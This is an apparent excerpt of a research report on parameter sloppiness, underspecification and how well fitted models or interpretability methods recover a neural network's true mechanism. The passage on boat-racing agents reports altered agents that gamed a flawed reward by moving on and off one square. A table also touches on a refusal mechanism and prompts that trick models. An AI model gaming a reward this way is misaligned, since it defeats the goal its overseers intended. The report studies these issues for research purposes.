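In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) computed these eigenvalues for 17 published models of processes such as daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling between cells. Each model is a set of differential equations for how the amounts of molecules change over time. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. The researchers treated the published parameter values as true and measured changes in a model's behaviour by the average squared change in its predicted time courses. They used the logarithms of the parameters so that equal steps were equal percentage changes, whatever the units.

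All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the eigenvalues spanned more than a factor of $10^6$. The distance the parameters can move in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ before behaviour changes by a given amount is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the sloppiest direction in those 16 models allows more than 1,000 times as much movement as the stiffest.

The eigenvalues were also spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between the combinations of parameters that matter and those that don't. Most of the directions mixed many parameters, much as the two directions in the sensor example each involve both weights. A modeller therefore can't simplify a sloppy model just by removing the unimportant parameters.

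More data of the same kind helps little. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how precisely each model's parameters could be estimated from 100 times as many data points as parameters, assuming 10% noise and a model that is exactly right. In most of the models, many parameters would still have a 95% interval whose upper end was more than twice its lower end.

The best-studied of the 17 models is Brown and colleagues' model of how rat cells respond to growth factors. They fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points (63 according to a later paper) from 14 experiments. The 95% interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. Even so, the model made tight predictions of how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

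Brown and colleagues made these predictions by drawing many parameter sets that were all consistent with the data, running the model with each, and checking how much the predictions varied. In a sloppy model, the sets can differ enormously and still give nearly the same prediction. Gutenkunst and colleagues consider a prediction from the best-fitting set alone to be of little value, because it doesn't show whether the other acceptable sets would give similar predictions.

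### Why separate measurements predict worse

An alternative is to measure each parameter directly. Gutenkunst and colleagues tested this approach by simulation on one of the predictions of Brown and colleagues. The prediction was the activity of ERK, a signalling protein, after a growth factor reaches a cell with one branch of the signalling pathway blocked. Only 24 of the 48 parameters matter for this prediction.

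| How the parameters are constrained | What is known about each | Prediction of ERK activity |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted together to 14 experiments | None to better than a factor of 50 | Tight |
| All 24 measured separately | Each to within 25% | About as tight |
| 23 measured, one estimated | 23 to within 25%, one to within a factor of 1,000 | Too uncertain to be useful |

Measuring even one such parameter to within 25% in a living cell would have been hard at the time, and this approach requires measuring all 24. In the last row, every parameter is known more precisely than after the original fit, yet the prediction is much worse. The parameter left out was a reaction rate, but leaving out any one of about 18 of the 24 would also make the prediction very uncertain.

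In the sensor example, suppose somebody measures $w_1$ and $w_2$ separately, each with an error of about 0.1. Because the two errors are unrelated, they usually change the sum of the weights, and the typical prediction error is 0.1. That is 100 times the error of the sloppy model in the first table, even though that model's weights are much further from the truth. Fitting the weights to the outputs avoids this problem because if $w_1$ comes out too high, $w_2$ has to come out too low. Errors in separate measurements don't compensate for each other in this way, so each measurement must be precise enough for the stiffest direction.

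Measurements of the parameters must also be complete. If $w_1$ is known exactly but $w_2$ only to within about 1, the typical prediction error is 0.7, because an error in $w_2$ also changes the sum $w_1 + w_2$, and the predictions are sensitive to that sum.

The plain distance used for recovery error counts all directions equally, so harmless and harmful errors of the same size get the same score. Under the weighted distance $\sqrt{\delta^{\top} H \delta}$, the sloppy model and the stiff one both score 0.001, which is their typical prediction error. This recovery score agrees with predictive accuracy, at least for small errors. But $H$ depends on which inputs go into the average, so anyone who uses the weighted distance still has to choose a set of test cases.

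### Neural networks

Trained neural networks also have many tiny eigenvalues. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) reports them in image classifiers, as well as in models of fly embryos and of a group of nerve cells in crabs. A trained network typically has a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero, whereas those of the cell models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

Exact symmetries account for some of the Hessian's near-zero eigenvalues. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) shows this for a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. With 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 3 outputs, the network has 130 weights, but the linear function it computes takes only $10 \times 3 = 30$ numbers to describe. The Hessian therefore has 100 zero eigenvalues, matching the 100 independent directions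 that the symmetries generate.

The data can make other eigenvalues small but not zero. In any model that is linear in its weights, the Hessian for squared error consists of average products of inputs, so inputs that nearly duplicate one another create sloppy directions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly duplicates, like the two sensors. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) find that the corresponding eigenvalues for collections of images, text and sounds cover a very large range and are spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) uses the input data to approximate the largest Hessian eigenvalues of networks with two layers of weights.

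Mao and colleagues mainly study how predictions change during training. They treat the probabilities that a partly trained network gives to each possible label, for every image in a dataset, as a single point in a space of predictions. The point traces a path as training goes on. In earlier experiments, several of the same researchers studied image classifiers with between 0.6 million and 50 million weights that differed in design, training method and many other settings. They found that the paths all stay close to a surface with few dimensions. Two dimensions captured 71% of the structure in the distances between the points, and 50 captured 98%.

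For linear regression, Mao and colleagues can prove why this happens. The error in the predictions splits into components, one for each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the inputs' correlation matrix. Each training step with step size $\alpha$ multiplies a component by

$$1 - \alpha\lambda$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a component with $\lambda = 1$ falls below a thousandth of its original size in 10 steps. A component with $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ still has 99.995% of its size after 100 steps. Training therefore moves the predictions a long way in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. The proof shows that the number of dimensions depends on how fast the eigenvalues of the inputs fall off, how large the random starting weights are compared with the true ones, and how long training lasts.

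The proofs cover linear regression and kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples, but not networks with several layers, even linear ones. The argument for deep networks relies on their resemblance to linear models. When the researchers constructed the low-dimensional surface using only linear models, it also represented the deep networks' paths faithfully. But a linear model with few inputs can make only a limited range of predictions, whereas a large deep network can fit even random labels. Mao and colleagues therefore argue that the low dimensionality comes from the task, not from a limit on what the network could do.

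They also stress that the predictions are similar but the weights differ vastly. This suggests that someone who copies a network by training a new one on the same kind of images may well get similar predictions, but it gives no reason to expect similar weights. It may also help explain why the copies that Jagielski and colleagues trained in repeated runs agreed much more on pictures of clothing than on random noise. In noise, neighbouring pixels no longer have similar values, so parameter directions that were sloppy for the pictures begin to affect the predictions.

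Anuragine and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Functional Equivalence and Geometric Diversity in Neural Network Approximations*, studied a much simpler case. They trained networks to approximate a few elementary mathematical functions, with and without noise, and examined the eigenvalues of the Hessian. They found large families of networks with indistinguishable behaviour but very different parameters, and the number of parameter directions that mattered was consistently low. These were small problems, and it's unclear how much the results add to the evidence on image classifiers.

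A more direct way to count the directions that matter is to keep only the leading ones and measure the network's performance. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's behavioural recovery rank as the smallest number of leading eigenvectors needed to recover a chosen level of performance. If this rank grows much more slowly than the number of parameters, the extra weights in larger networks mostly add sloppy directions.

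### Flat for the outputs, steep inside

Moving a network's parameters in a sloppy direction, one that barely affects its outputs, can still greatly change its internal activity. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed analytically that linear networks with two layers of weights can compute the same function while representing their inputs differently, and they found the same in simulations of nonlinear networks.

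Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, searched for such cases around a single trained network. Their method takes a small step in directions with near-zero eigenvalues, retrains briefly to restore the original outputs, and repeats. They can also steer the steps, for example towards networks whose internal activity differs as much as possible from the original's.

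They applied this to an image classifier with 22 million parameters, matching its outputs on 512 images. The weights changed by only 1.3% of their overall size, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, dropped by less than 1%. But by a common measure of similarity, the altered network's internal activity was less like the original's than the activity of any of seven other trained models, or even of an untrained network.

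The altered network would count as a good copy by both criteria in this report, because its weights and predictions are close to the original's. But an engineer who used it to study the original's internal activity would be badly misled. The search was designed to find the largest difference possible, so the result shows what can happen, not what usually does. In a smaller experiment on networks with a simple memory task, searches that were not steered toward large differences still produced internal differences about as large as those between separately trained networks.

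The altered memory networks still solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy. However, one was less robust when Huang and colleagues disturbed its internal state, and another's memories drifted when they had to be held for longer than usual.

### What the eigenvalues leave out

White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that sloppiness is different from unidentifiability, although people often treat the two as the same. Sloppiness depends on the ratios between the eigenvalues of the Fisher information, while identifiability in practice depends on how large they are compared with the noise. If the eigenvalues are $10^{10}$ and $10^{4}$, they differ by a factor of a million, but the uncertainties are 0.00001 and 0.01, so both combinations of parameters are well determined. A model can also be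 unidentifiable without being sloppy, for instance if its eigenvalues fall into a group of large values and a group of tiny ones.

Another difficulty is that the eigenvalues depend on how the parameters are expressed. Switching a length from metres to nanometres changes them without changing the model's behaviour. Rescaling a network's weights has the same effect. For the network $b(ax)$, with inputs whose average square is 1, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and $a^2 + b^2$. The weights $a = 2, b = 3$ and $a = 6, b = 1$ both give the function $6x$, but the nonzero eigenvalue is 13 for the first pair and 37 for the second.

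Taking logarithms of the parameters, as Gutenkunst and colleagues did, removes the effect of units but not of every other way of rewriting the parameters. A better approach is to vary a combination of parameters across all its permitted values and record the range of predictions that results. This range doesn't depend on how the parameters are written. White and colleagues report that in sloppy models the ranges often shrink in the same steady way as the eigenvalues, so sloppiness usually isn't just a result of the choice of parameters.

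The Hessian is also reliable only for small parameter shifts. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of two loss functions, $u^2 + s^4$ and $u^2 + s^6$. Both have a Hessian eigenvalue of zero in the direction of $s$. Shifting $s$ by 0.1 barely changes either loss, but shifting it by 2 raises one by 16 and the other by 64. This is why Huang and colleagues had to keep correcting the outputs as they moved through parameter space. In the growth-factor model, extensive random sampling of parameter sets showed that the sloppiness extended well beyond small shifts.

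### When better parameters give worse predictions

When ordinary data leave some directions sloppy, researchers can look for experiments that make them stiff. In the sensor example, disconnecting one sensor would be enough. Apgar and colleagues proposed this approach for the growth-factor model. They picked five experiments from more than 160,000 candidates, and their simulations predicted that these five together would determine all 48 parameters to within 10%. So the parameters of a sloppy model can be recovered, contrary to what Gutenkunst and colleagues had been inclined to think.

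White and colleagues asked what would happen if the model was only approximately right, as models of cells always are. They built a more detailed version with 70 parameters, in which each reaction happens in two steps instead of one, and used it in place of the real cell. They simulated the five experiments on the detailed version and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results.

The fit failed. With 7,000 data points, a good model would have had a total squared error (in units of the noise) of about 7,000, but the best fits typically exceeded 100,000 and never got below 96,000. The parameters were now apparently known to within about 40%, where some had previously been uncertain by a factor of a million, but the model's errors were so large that its predictions covered nearly the whole range of possible outcomes. Details that hadn't mattered in the original experiments affected the new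 ones, and White and colleagues estimate that at least 60 parameters would be needed to describe them.

White and colleagues found the same problem with real data. A six-parameter model described how cells in the intestines of mice survive two doses of radiation, and it correctly reproduced the difference in effect between a large dose followed by a small one and the reverse. They then increased the number of experiments from 19 to 35, choosing the new ones to determine the model's parameters better. The model's estimated error rose from 0.76 to 2.0 times the experimental noise, and the refitted model no longer predicted the difference.

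The new experiments seem to have been useful, as a defender of parameter recovery could argue, because they revealed that the model was incomplete. But if the model was incomplete, its fitted values were never going to be the true ones. White and colleagues suggest choosing experiments that constrain the desired prediction and leaving the other parameters sloppy. Another option is to simplify the model. An 18-parameter version of the growth-factor model fits the original observations, and all of its parameters are identifiable from them.

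This objection is weaker when the inferred model is a copy of a network's weights. When Liu and colleagues recovered eight-layer networks, they knew the number and size of the layers, so their model left nothing out, and carefully chosen inputs brought their estimates closer to the true weights. A circuit or a formula for a language model's choices leaves out nearly everything else in the network. Experiments designed to estimate its parameters precisely could easily make some of those omitted parts affect the behaviour.

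### How much of the predictive success sloppiness explains

Sloppiness explains why wrong parameters need not spoil a prediction, but not why the growth-factor model's equations were good enough to predict well. The model succeeded partly because its equations included the reactions that mattered in those experiments, which decades of cell biology had identified. A model with the wrong equations can be just as sloppy. Gutenkunst and colleagues compared the outputs of each of the 17 models with the same model's outputs at other parameter values, which shows that the models are sloppy but not that they predict what cells do.

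The explanation also covers only predictions that depend on the same stiff combinations as the data, and predictions about a different question may depend on others. Huang and colleagues trained agents to race a boat around a track, then altered the agents' weights to change their actions as much as possible while keeping their score on a flawed reward the same. This reward gave 3 points each time the boat entered certain squares in the right direction. Of ten altered agents, the three that had changed most earned their points by moving on and off a single square without making any progress around the track, so they did very badly on the intended reward.

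Brown and colleagues' method gives some protection against this. Someone who has fitted many versions of the sensor model to ordinary readings can use each one to predict what the target would output with the second sensor disconnected. The predictions will differ widely, which indicates that the data do not determine the answer. The same check is possible with several copies of a neural network. But it only detects uncertainty about the parameters. If every version leaves out the same mechanism, their predictions can all agree and still be wrong.

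## Which predictions count as a test

An inferred model can predict held-out data perfectly and still be wrong about what the target responds to, because held-out data share the coincidences of the data used for fitting. Suppose a target reads two numbers and outputs the first, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the two numbers are equal in every recorded case. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ then all have zero prediction error, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. A single test with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ can, because the models output 1, 0 and 0.5, and the target outputs 1.

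### Choosing the interventions

Prediction error is an average over whatever interventions the tester chooses, including the option of changing nothing. Let $\pi(i)$ be the weight that the tester gives to intervention $i$, and let $f_i$ and $\hat f_i$ be the outputs of the target and the model under it. Then

$$E_{\text{pred}}(\pi) = \sum_i \pi(i)\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(\hat f_i(x),\, f_i(x)\big)\big]$$

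Ordinary held-out testing gives all the weight to cases with no intervention. A fourth model, $0.9x_1$, uses the right input, but its output is 10% too low. If both inputs are 1 in the ordinary cases and the intervention that sets $x_2$ to 0 has weight $p$, the error of $0.9x_1$ is 0.1 for any $p$, while the error of the model $x_2$ is $p$. The model that uses the wrong input therefore has the lower error only when $p$ is below 0.1.

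The equivalence class depends only on which interventions the tester permits, not on their weights. Each new intervention adds a condition that members must meet, so the class can shrink or stay the same but can't grow. Among weighted sums $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the ordinary data allow every pair with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, and the one intervention leaves only $w_1 = 1, w_2 = 0$. If the candidates also include "the larger of the two numbers", that model remains too, because it also outputs 1. A second intervention, $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, would remove it, whereas setting both numbers to 7 would remove no candidates.

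With enough different interventions, the only models that predict every result correctly are the target and those not distinguishable from it under any permitted intervention. Perfect prediction then amounts to parameter recovery up to symmetry.

This argument holds only if a model must pass every test separately. If a low average error is enough, adding 99 ordinary cases to the one intervention that $x_2$ fails lowers $x_2$'s average error from 1 to 0.01. The target must also be among the candidates. Otherwise the tests can eliminate every candidate, which is roughly what happened when White and colleagues fitted a simplified cell model to more demanding experiments.

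The usual tests can be put in order by the wrong models they are able to expose:

| Test | A wrong model it can expose |
|---|---|
| Held-out cases | A memorised list of the fitting data |
| Inputs from a different source | $x_2$, if the two numbers happen to differ there |
| Interventions on inputs | $x_2$, because the tester makes the numbers differ |
| Interventions on internal parts | $a = 6, b = 1$ as a model of $b(ax)$ with $a = 2, b = 3$ |
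| Further training | The same model of $b(ax)$, from outputs alone |

Internal interventions and further training can separate models that agree on every possible input.

### New sources and altered inputs

Machine learning met this problem first in networks that model the world. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks with equally good held-out performance. One of their examples is a simulated epidemic, in which the number of infected people $I$ in a population of $N$ changes at the rate

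$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}$$

Here $S$ is the number of people still susceptible, $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early on, $S$ is close to $N$, so infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early data determine only that difference. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ per day and $D = 10$ days has the same early growth rate, 0.2 per day, as one with $\beta = 0.7$ per day and $D = 2$ days. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with under 5%. The equations are exactly right, so the whole forecasting error comes from failing to recover two parameters.

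D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary images barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. The spread matters more here than the drop, because all 50 copies would have failed alike if the training data had led them to the same bad rule. A small spread would have been only weak evidence that the data allow just one rule, since retraining with new seeds explores few of the possible alternatives.

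An intervention on the input can change just one thing, whereas a new source changes many at once. D'Amour and colleagues trained versions of the language model BERT to score how similar two sentences are. They used each version to compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. All the versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test, but the correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions.

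Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built the $x_1 = x_2$ problem into a training set. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. A counting rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, fits the training data. So does a nesting rule, which also requires the parentheses to be properly nested. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. On strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but aren't properly nested, some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule.

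A small third group of networks judged the new strings by their first symbol alone. They can't have used this rule on the familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled half of those they should reject. An accurate account of how they handled the familiar strings would therefore have failed to predict their behaviour on the new ones.

### Interventions on internal parts

Fixing the hidden value of $b(ax)$ at 1 distinguished the far model, $a = 6$ and $b = 1$, from the target, because the model output 1 and the target output 3. That test relied on a hidden value of 1 in the target corresponding to a hidden value of 1 in the model. If a researcher instead maps each hidden value in the target to three times that value in the model, then fixing the target's hidden value at 1 means fixing the model's at 3. Both now output 3, and the far model passes every test of this kind. Testing a model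 with internal interventions always requires a map between the parts of the target and the parts of the model, and researchers usually have to fit that map too.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a fitted map can hide when researchers test whether a network carries out some algorithm. In such a test, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, takes the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables in one run, and transplants it into the other. The algorithm predicts the resulting output, and the score is the share of these predictions that are correct. An invertible map, fitted beforehand, determines which part of the hidden state to move.

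Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every network aligns perfectly with every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different hidden states and that some hidden state produces each possible output. Roughly, a flexible enough map can compute the input from the hidden state, run the algorithm itself, and return a hidden state that produces the required answer. Their experiments support this result. On a task that requires identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something, the fitted maps scored 100% on language models whose weights were still random.

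Most researchers use linear maps, which don't allow this. But using a linear map means assuming that the network stores information linearly, and there is evidence that it stores some information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. Their experiments do suggest fitting the same kind of map to a random network and giving credit only for accuracy beyond that baseline. They also find that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the simplicity of a successful map is probably some evidence in itself.

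The results of internal tests also depend on which inputs the researcher runs. Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns in their networks by making every attention head weigh all earlier symbols equally. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on the new strings often changed greatly. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). They suspect that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar strings but fail on new ones. If so, a component that seems dispensable when tested on familiar strings may matter a lot on new ones.

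*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) is more encouraging. Its method finds the internal features that cause correct answers on familiar inputs, then predicts that the network will answer a new input correctly if it uses the same features. The paper compares this approach with existing methods on five tasks. This is compatible with the parentheses result, because a feature that is still in use is a good sign that the answer will be right, even if disabling it has different effects on familiar and new inputs.

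### Further training

Training a network a little further can reveal differences that no input reveals. The target $b(ax)$ and the far model both compute $6x$. Train each of them towards $7x$ by gradient descent, which changes each parameter in proportion to its influence on the error. The output is $abx$, so the influence of $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the other way round. Here is one step of size 0.01, with squared error and inputs whose average square is 1:

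| | Before | After one step | New function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $a = 2,\; b = 3$ | $a = 2.03,\; b = 3.02$ | about $6.13x$ |
| Far model | $a = 6,\; b = 1$ | $a = 6.01,\; b = 1.06$ | about $6.37x$ |

The product grows by about $0.01(a^2 + b^2)$. An observer who sees only the target's outputs before and after the step can therefore work out that $ab = 6$ and $a^2 + b^2 = 13$. This means $a$ and $b$ are either 2 and 3 or −2 and −3, in either order.

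*Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) finds the same effect in recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in as they process a sequence. The simplest network in the paper is linear and has four lists of weights: one for the input, two for the feedback and one for the output. Its behaviour depends on only four numbers, each measuring how well one list lines up with another. How it learns depends on six more, which Ger and Barak call invisible because they don't affect the current outputs.

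Ger and Barak built two networks that matched on the four visible numbers and differed on the invisible ones. The networks had identical outputs and identical values for the two quantities that summarise their internal activity. Adding noise to the inputs revealed no difference between the networks. When they trained both on the same task, the outputs diverged, and only one network's error plateaued.

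The invisible numbers can also depend on a network's earlier training. In simulations of nonlinear networks, Ger and Barak trained each network on one of two tasks and then trained them all on a third. With a little noise added to the measurements, a classifier could identify a network's first task from the invisible numbers, but did no better than chance with the visible ones. Which numbers are invisible depends on the type of network. Three of the six affect the outputs if the units are nonlinear.

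All of this concerns the simplest kind of feedback, and the nonlinear theory assumes that the weights stay roughly normally distributed during training. Forecasting how the target will change with further training also tests more than the inferred parameters, because the tester has to know the training method. A failed forecast may be due to a mistake about that method.

### What each kind of evidence supports

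Many published claims about the inside of networks go further than the tests behind them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue this in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They use a ladder of three kinds of question from Judea Pearl's work on causation: what goes with what, what happens on average if somebody changes something, and what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence for an answer on one rung does not support a claim on the next. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

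| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at a layer predicts refusal | Refusal is decodable from that layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | Intervening there affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new ways of tricking the model |
| On one prompt where the model complied, a change would have made it refuse | The change works for that prompt | The change works for other prompts |

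In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The team counted verbs such as "encodes" as causal, so the figure reflects loose wording as well as actual overreach.

The third rung is arguably easier to reach in networks than elsewhere. An engineer with the weights can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't repeat a patient's last week without the drug. Joshi and colleagues point out that the engineer still has to specify what else to hold fixed. When one part of the network is disabled, another may take over, so whether the first part counts as necessary depends on whether the engineer allows this.

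A low error during fitting does not show that a method found the right factors. Suppose two numbers, $s$ for speech and $m$ for music, fully describe a network's activity. A method that uses $s + m$ and $s - m$ instead can also reconstruct the activity perfectly, because $s$ and $m$ can be computed from them, but neither of its numbers represents speech or music alone.

It can help to prefer descriptions in which few numbers are active at once. If speech and music rarely occur together, the plain description usually has one active number and the mixed one has two. But if they always occur together and equally strongly, $s - m$ is always zero and the mixed description looks simpler. Data in which speech and music vary separately settles the question, just as data with $x_1 \neq x_2$ did in the first example.

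How precisely the factors must be recovered depends on the use, and Joshi and colleagues suggest minimum requirements for several. Classifying activity into two groups requires recovering the factors only up to a linear remixing and a shift. Steering a model's behaviour requires identifying the right group of factors, and editing a single piece of its knowledge requires identifying the individual factor.

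### Prediction without the right mechanism

Some researchers would stop looking for the true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and others the pragmatic view that researchers should choose practical tasks that stand in for their ultimate goal, and judge an explanation by whether it helps with those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is evidence about the goal only if it rules out explanations that would work for the task but not for the goal. The model $x_2$ is such an explanation if the stand-in task never makes the two numbers differ.

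Results from the parentheses networks partly support the pragmatists. Using only familiar strings, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that tracked where a string broke the nesting rule. Networks with such heads were more likely to apply the rule to the new strings. Most of these heads were of a type whose preference depended on how the string ended. When the researchers disabled attention in networks where this type was active on the new strings, the networks followed the rule more closely. The presence of the heads therefore predicted use of the rule, even though the heads reduced it in these networks.

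That is a success for prediction but not for control. An engineer who wanted to stop a network from using the nesting rule might well have disabled those heads and got the opposite result. On the pragmatic view, an explanation should provide both prediction and control, but it can provide one without the other.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, also put prediction first, but they want predictions to follow from an understanding of the mechanism. They think the strongest way to evaluate a network is to work out from its internals where it should fail, then build inputs to check. They describe a translation network trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads it to choose the masculine form in Spanish could be detecting either doctors or men. The network is biased if the neuron detects doctors,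 but is only marking gender if it detects men. As in the $x_1 = x_2$ example, the two features always occur together in training, so separating the two readings takes a new input, such as a sentence about a female doctor. A researcher who noticed that the network hardly distinguishes the two concepts internally could think of that test before anyone had reported a mistranslation.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods by whether their claims can be proved wrong, reproduced and used for prediction. None meets all three standards, and attention patterns meet none. The rating on prediction seems too harsh, at least in small networks, because Li and colleagues did use attention patterns to predict behavior. But they had 270 networks and could check which rule each one followed on the new strings. Someone studying a single large language model has no such population to learn from, so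 a forecast about it has to rest on some account of how that model works.

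## Whether the best predictor is the true model

A researcher with several candidate models of one target will usually test them all on held-out data and keep the one with the lowest error. Model recovery succeeds if that model is the one that generated the data. Nobody can check this with a real target, but a simulation can show how often the procedure would work. The researcher generates artificial data from one candidate, then fits every candidate to those data from scratch, including the one that generated them. The researcher repeats this with each candidate as the generator and counts how often the generator predicts best.

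The parameter recovery tests in *Inferring Hidden Motives* assumed the true model was known and checked whether its parameter values could be recovered, whereas here the true model must itself be identified.

The procedure can fail when the researcher may mix a network's activities to fit the target. Suppose network A represents a picture by two activities, its size $s$ and its brightness $c$, while network B uses $s + c$ and $s - c$. The target compares pictures by size alone. If the researcher may only turn each activity up or down, A can match the target by turning brightness off, but B cannot, because both of its activities contain brightness. If the researcher may also mix activities, B can add its two together to get $2s$. It then predicts exactly as well as A, so predictive accuracy is no longer evidence that A is the right network.

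### Twenty vision networks

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran this kind of simulation on a large scale. They wanted to know which image networks represent pictures as people do, but the target in their simulations was always a network, so the results also apply to identifying an AI system from its choices.

The human data came from a task in which people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. Avitan and Golan had 4.5 million of these judgments, covering 1,854 photographs, and 20 networks with different designs and training. To turn a network into a chooser, they took its final-layer activity for each photograph, multiplied it by an adjustable matrix $W$, and measured the similarity $S$ of two photographs by the inner product of the results. The odd one out is the photograph left over from the most similar pair, so the probability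 of choosing $a$ depends on how similar $b$ and $c$ are:

$$p(a) = \frac{\exp(S_{bc}/T)}{\exp(S_{ab}/T) + \exp(S_{ac}/T) + \exp(S_{bc}/T)}$$

If $S_{bc} = 2$, $S_{ab} = 1$, $S_{ac} = 0$ and $T = 1$, the network picks $a$ 67% of the time, $c$ 24% and $b$ 9%. A lower $T$ makes its choices more consistent. Avitan and Golan set $T$ so that the artificial answers varied as much as human ones. When about 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets, the majority view of the others predicted a person's answer 67.8% of the time, so even a perfect model would score about 68% at most.

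The matrix $W$ has one row and one column for every unit in the layer. The layers had between 512 and 4,096 units, so $W$ had between 262,000 and 16.8 million adjustable numbers. A penalty pulled $W$ towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which would only rescale the network's own similarities.

Avitan and Golan first fitted each of the 20 networks to the human judgments and used the fitted networks as generators. For each of 18 data sizes, they produced 30 artificial datasets from every generator, for a total of 600 simulations per size. They then refitted all 20 networks to each dataset and scored them on photographs not used in the fitting. Picking a winner at random would identify the generator 5% of the time.

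| Artificial answers used for fitting | How often the generator predicted best |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | Under 20% |
| 100,000 | Under 50% |
| 4.2 million | Under 80% |

Even with 4.2 million answers, a wrong network predicted best more than a fifth of the time. This happened although the network that generated the answers was always among the candidates, the formula for turning activity into choices was exactly right, and the test photographs were new.

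Avitan and Golan tested whether networks with more units predicted best because they had more adjustable parameters. They reduced every network to its 500 strongest directions of activity, so that each had a $500 \times 500$ matrix, but recovery did not improve. When they added ten candidates, most of them trained to match images with text, recovery levelled off at around 70%.

Even the generator's type of architecture (convolutional network or vision transformer) was hard to identify. With the 30 candidates, the winner was of the same type as the generator only about 70% of the time. Since there were two types, a randomly chosen candidate would match at least half the time.

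Earlier simulations gave more favourable results. In one that Avitan and Golan review, Han and colleagues used noiseless network activity as the data, and linear regression correctly identified most of the networks. A choice between three photographs provides much less information than a full list of activities, and noise at the human level reduces it further. Avitan and Golan caution that their results don't show how severe the problem is for recordings of neural activity.

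### How the true network loses

The mistakes were systematic. OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 repeatedly ranked first on data that other networks had generated. Four of the 20 networks that generated data had an average rank worse than second on their own data.

To find out why, Avitan and Golan looked for properties of the networks that predicted the difference in accuracy between the generator and each rival. One was how much a network's representational geometry, the distances between its internal responses to each pair of photographs, shifted when the network was fitted to human judgments. They measured this shift as 1 minus the correlation between the distances before and after fitting. It ranged from 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 to 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2. An increase of one standard deviation in the generator's shift cut its lead over a rival by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while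 the same increase in the rival's shift widened the lead by about half a standard deviation.

A likely explanation is that fitting to human judgments moved all 20 networks towards the same human-like geometry, so the artificial answers looked broadly human whichever network had generated them. If the generating network had needed a $W$ that changed its geometry drastically, refitting it meant estimating that $W$ again from noisy answers. A different network that was already human-like needed a smaller change to fit the same answers.

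The other property was effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the activity really uses. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activity along its $i$-th principal direction, the effective dimension is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

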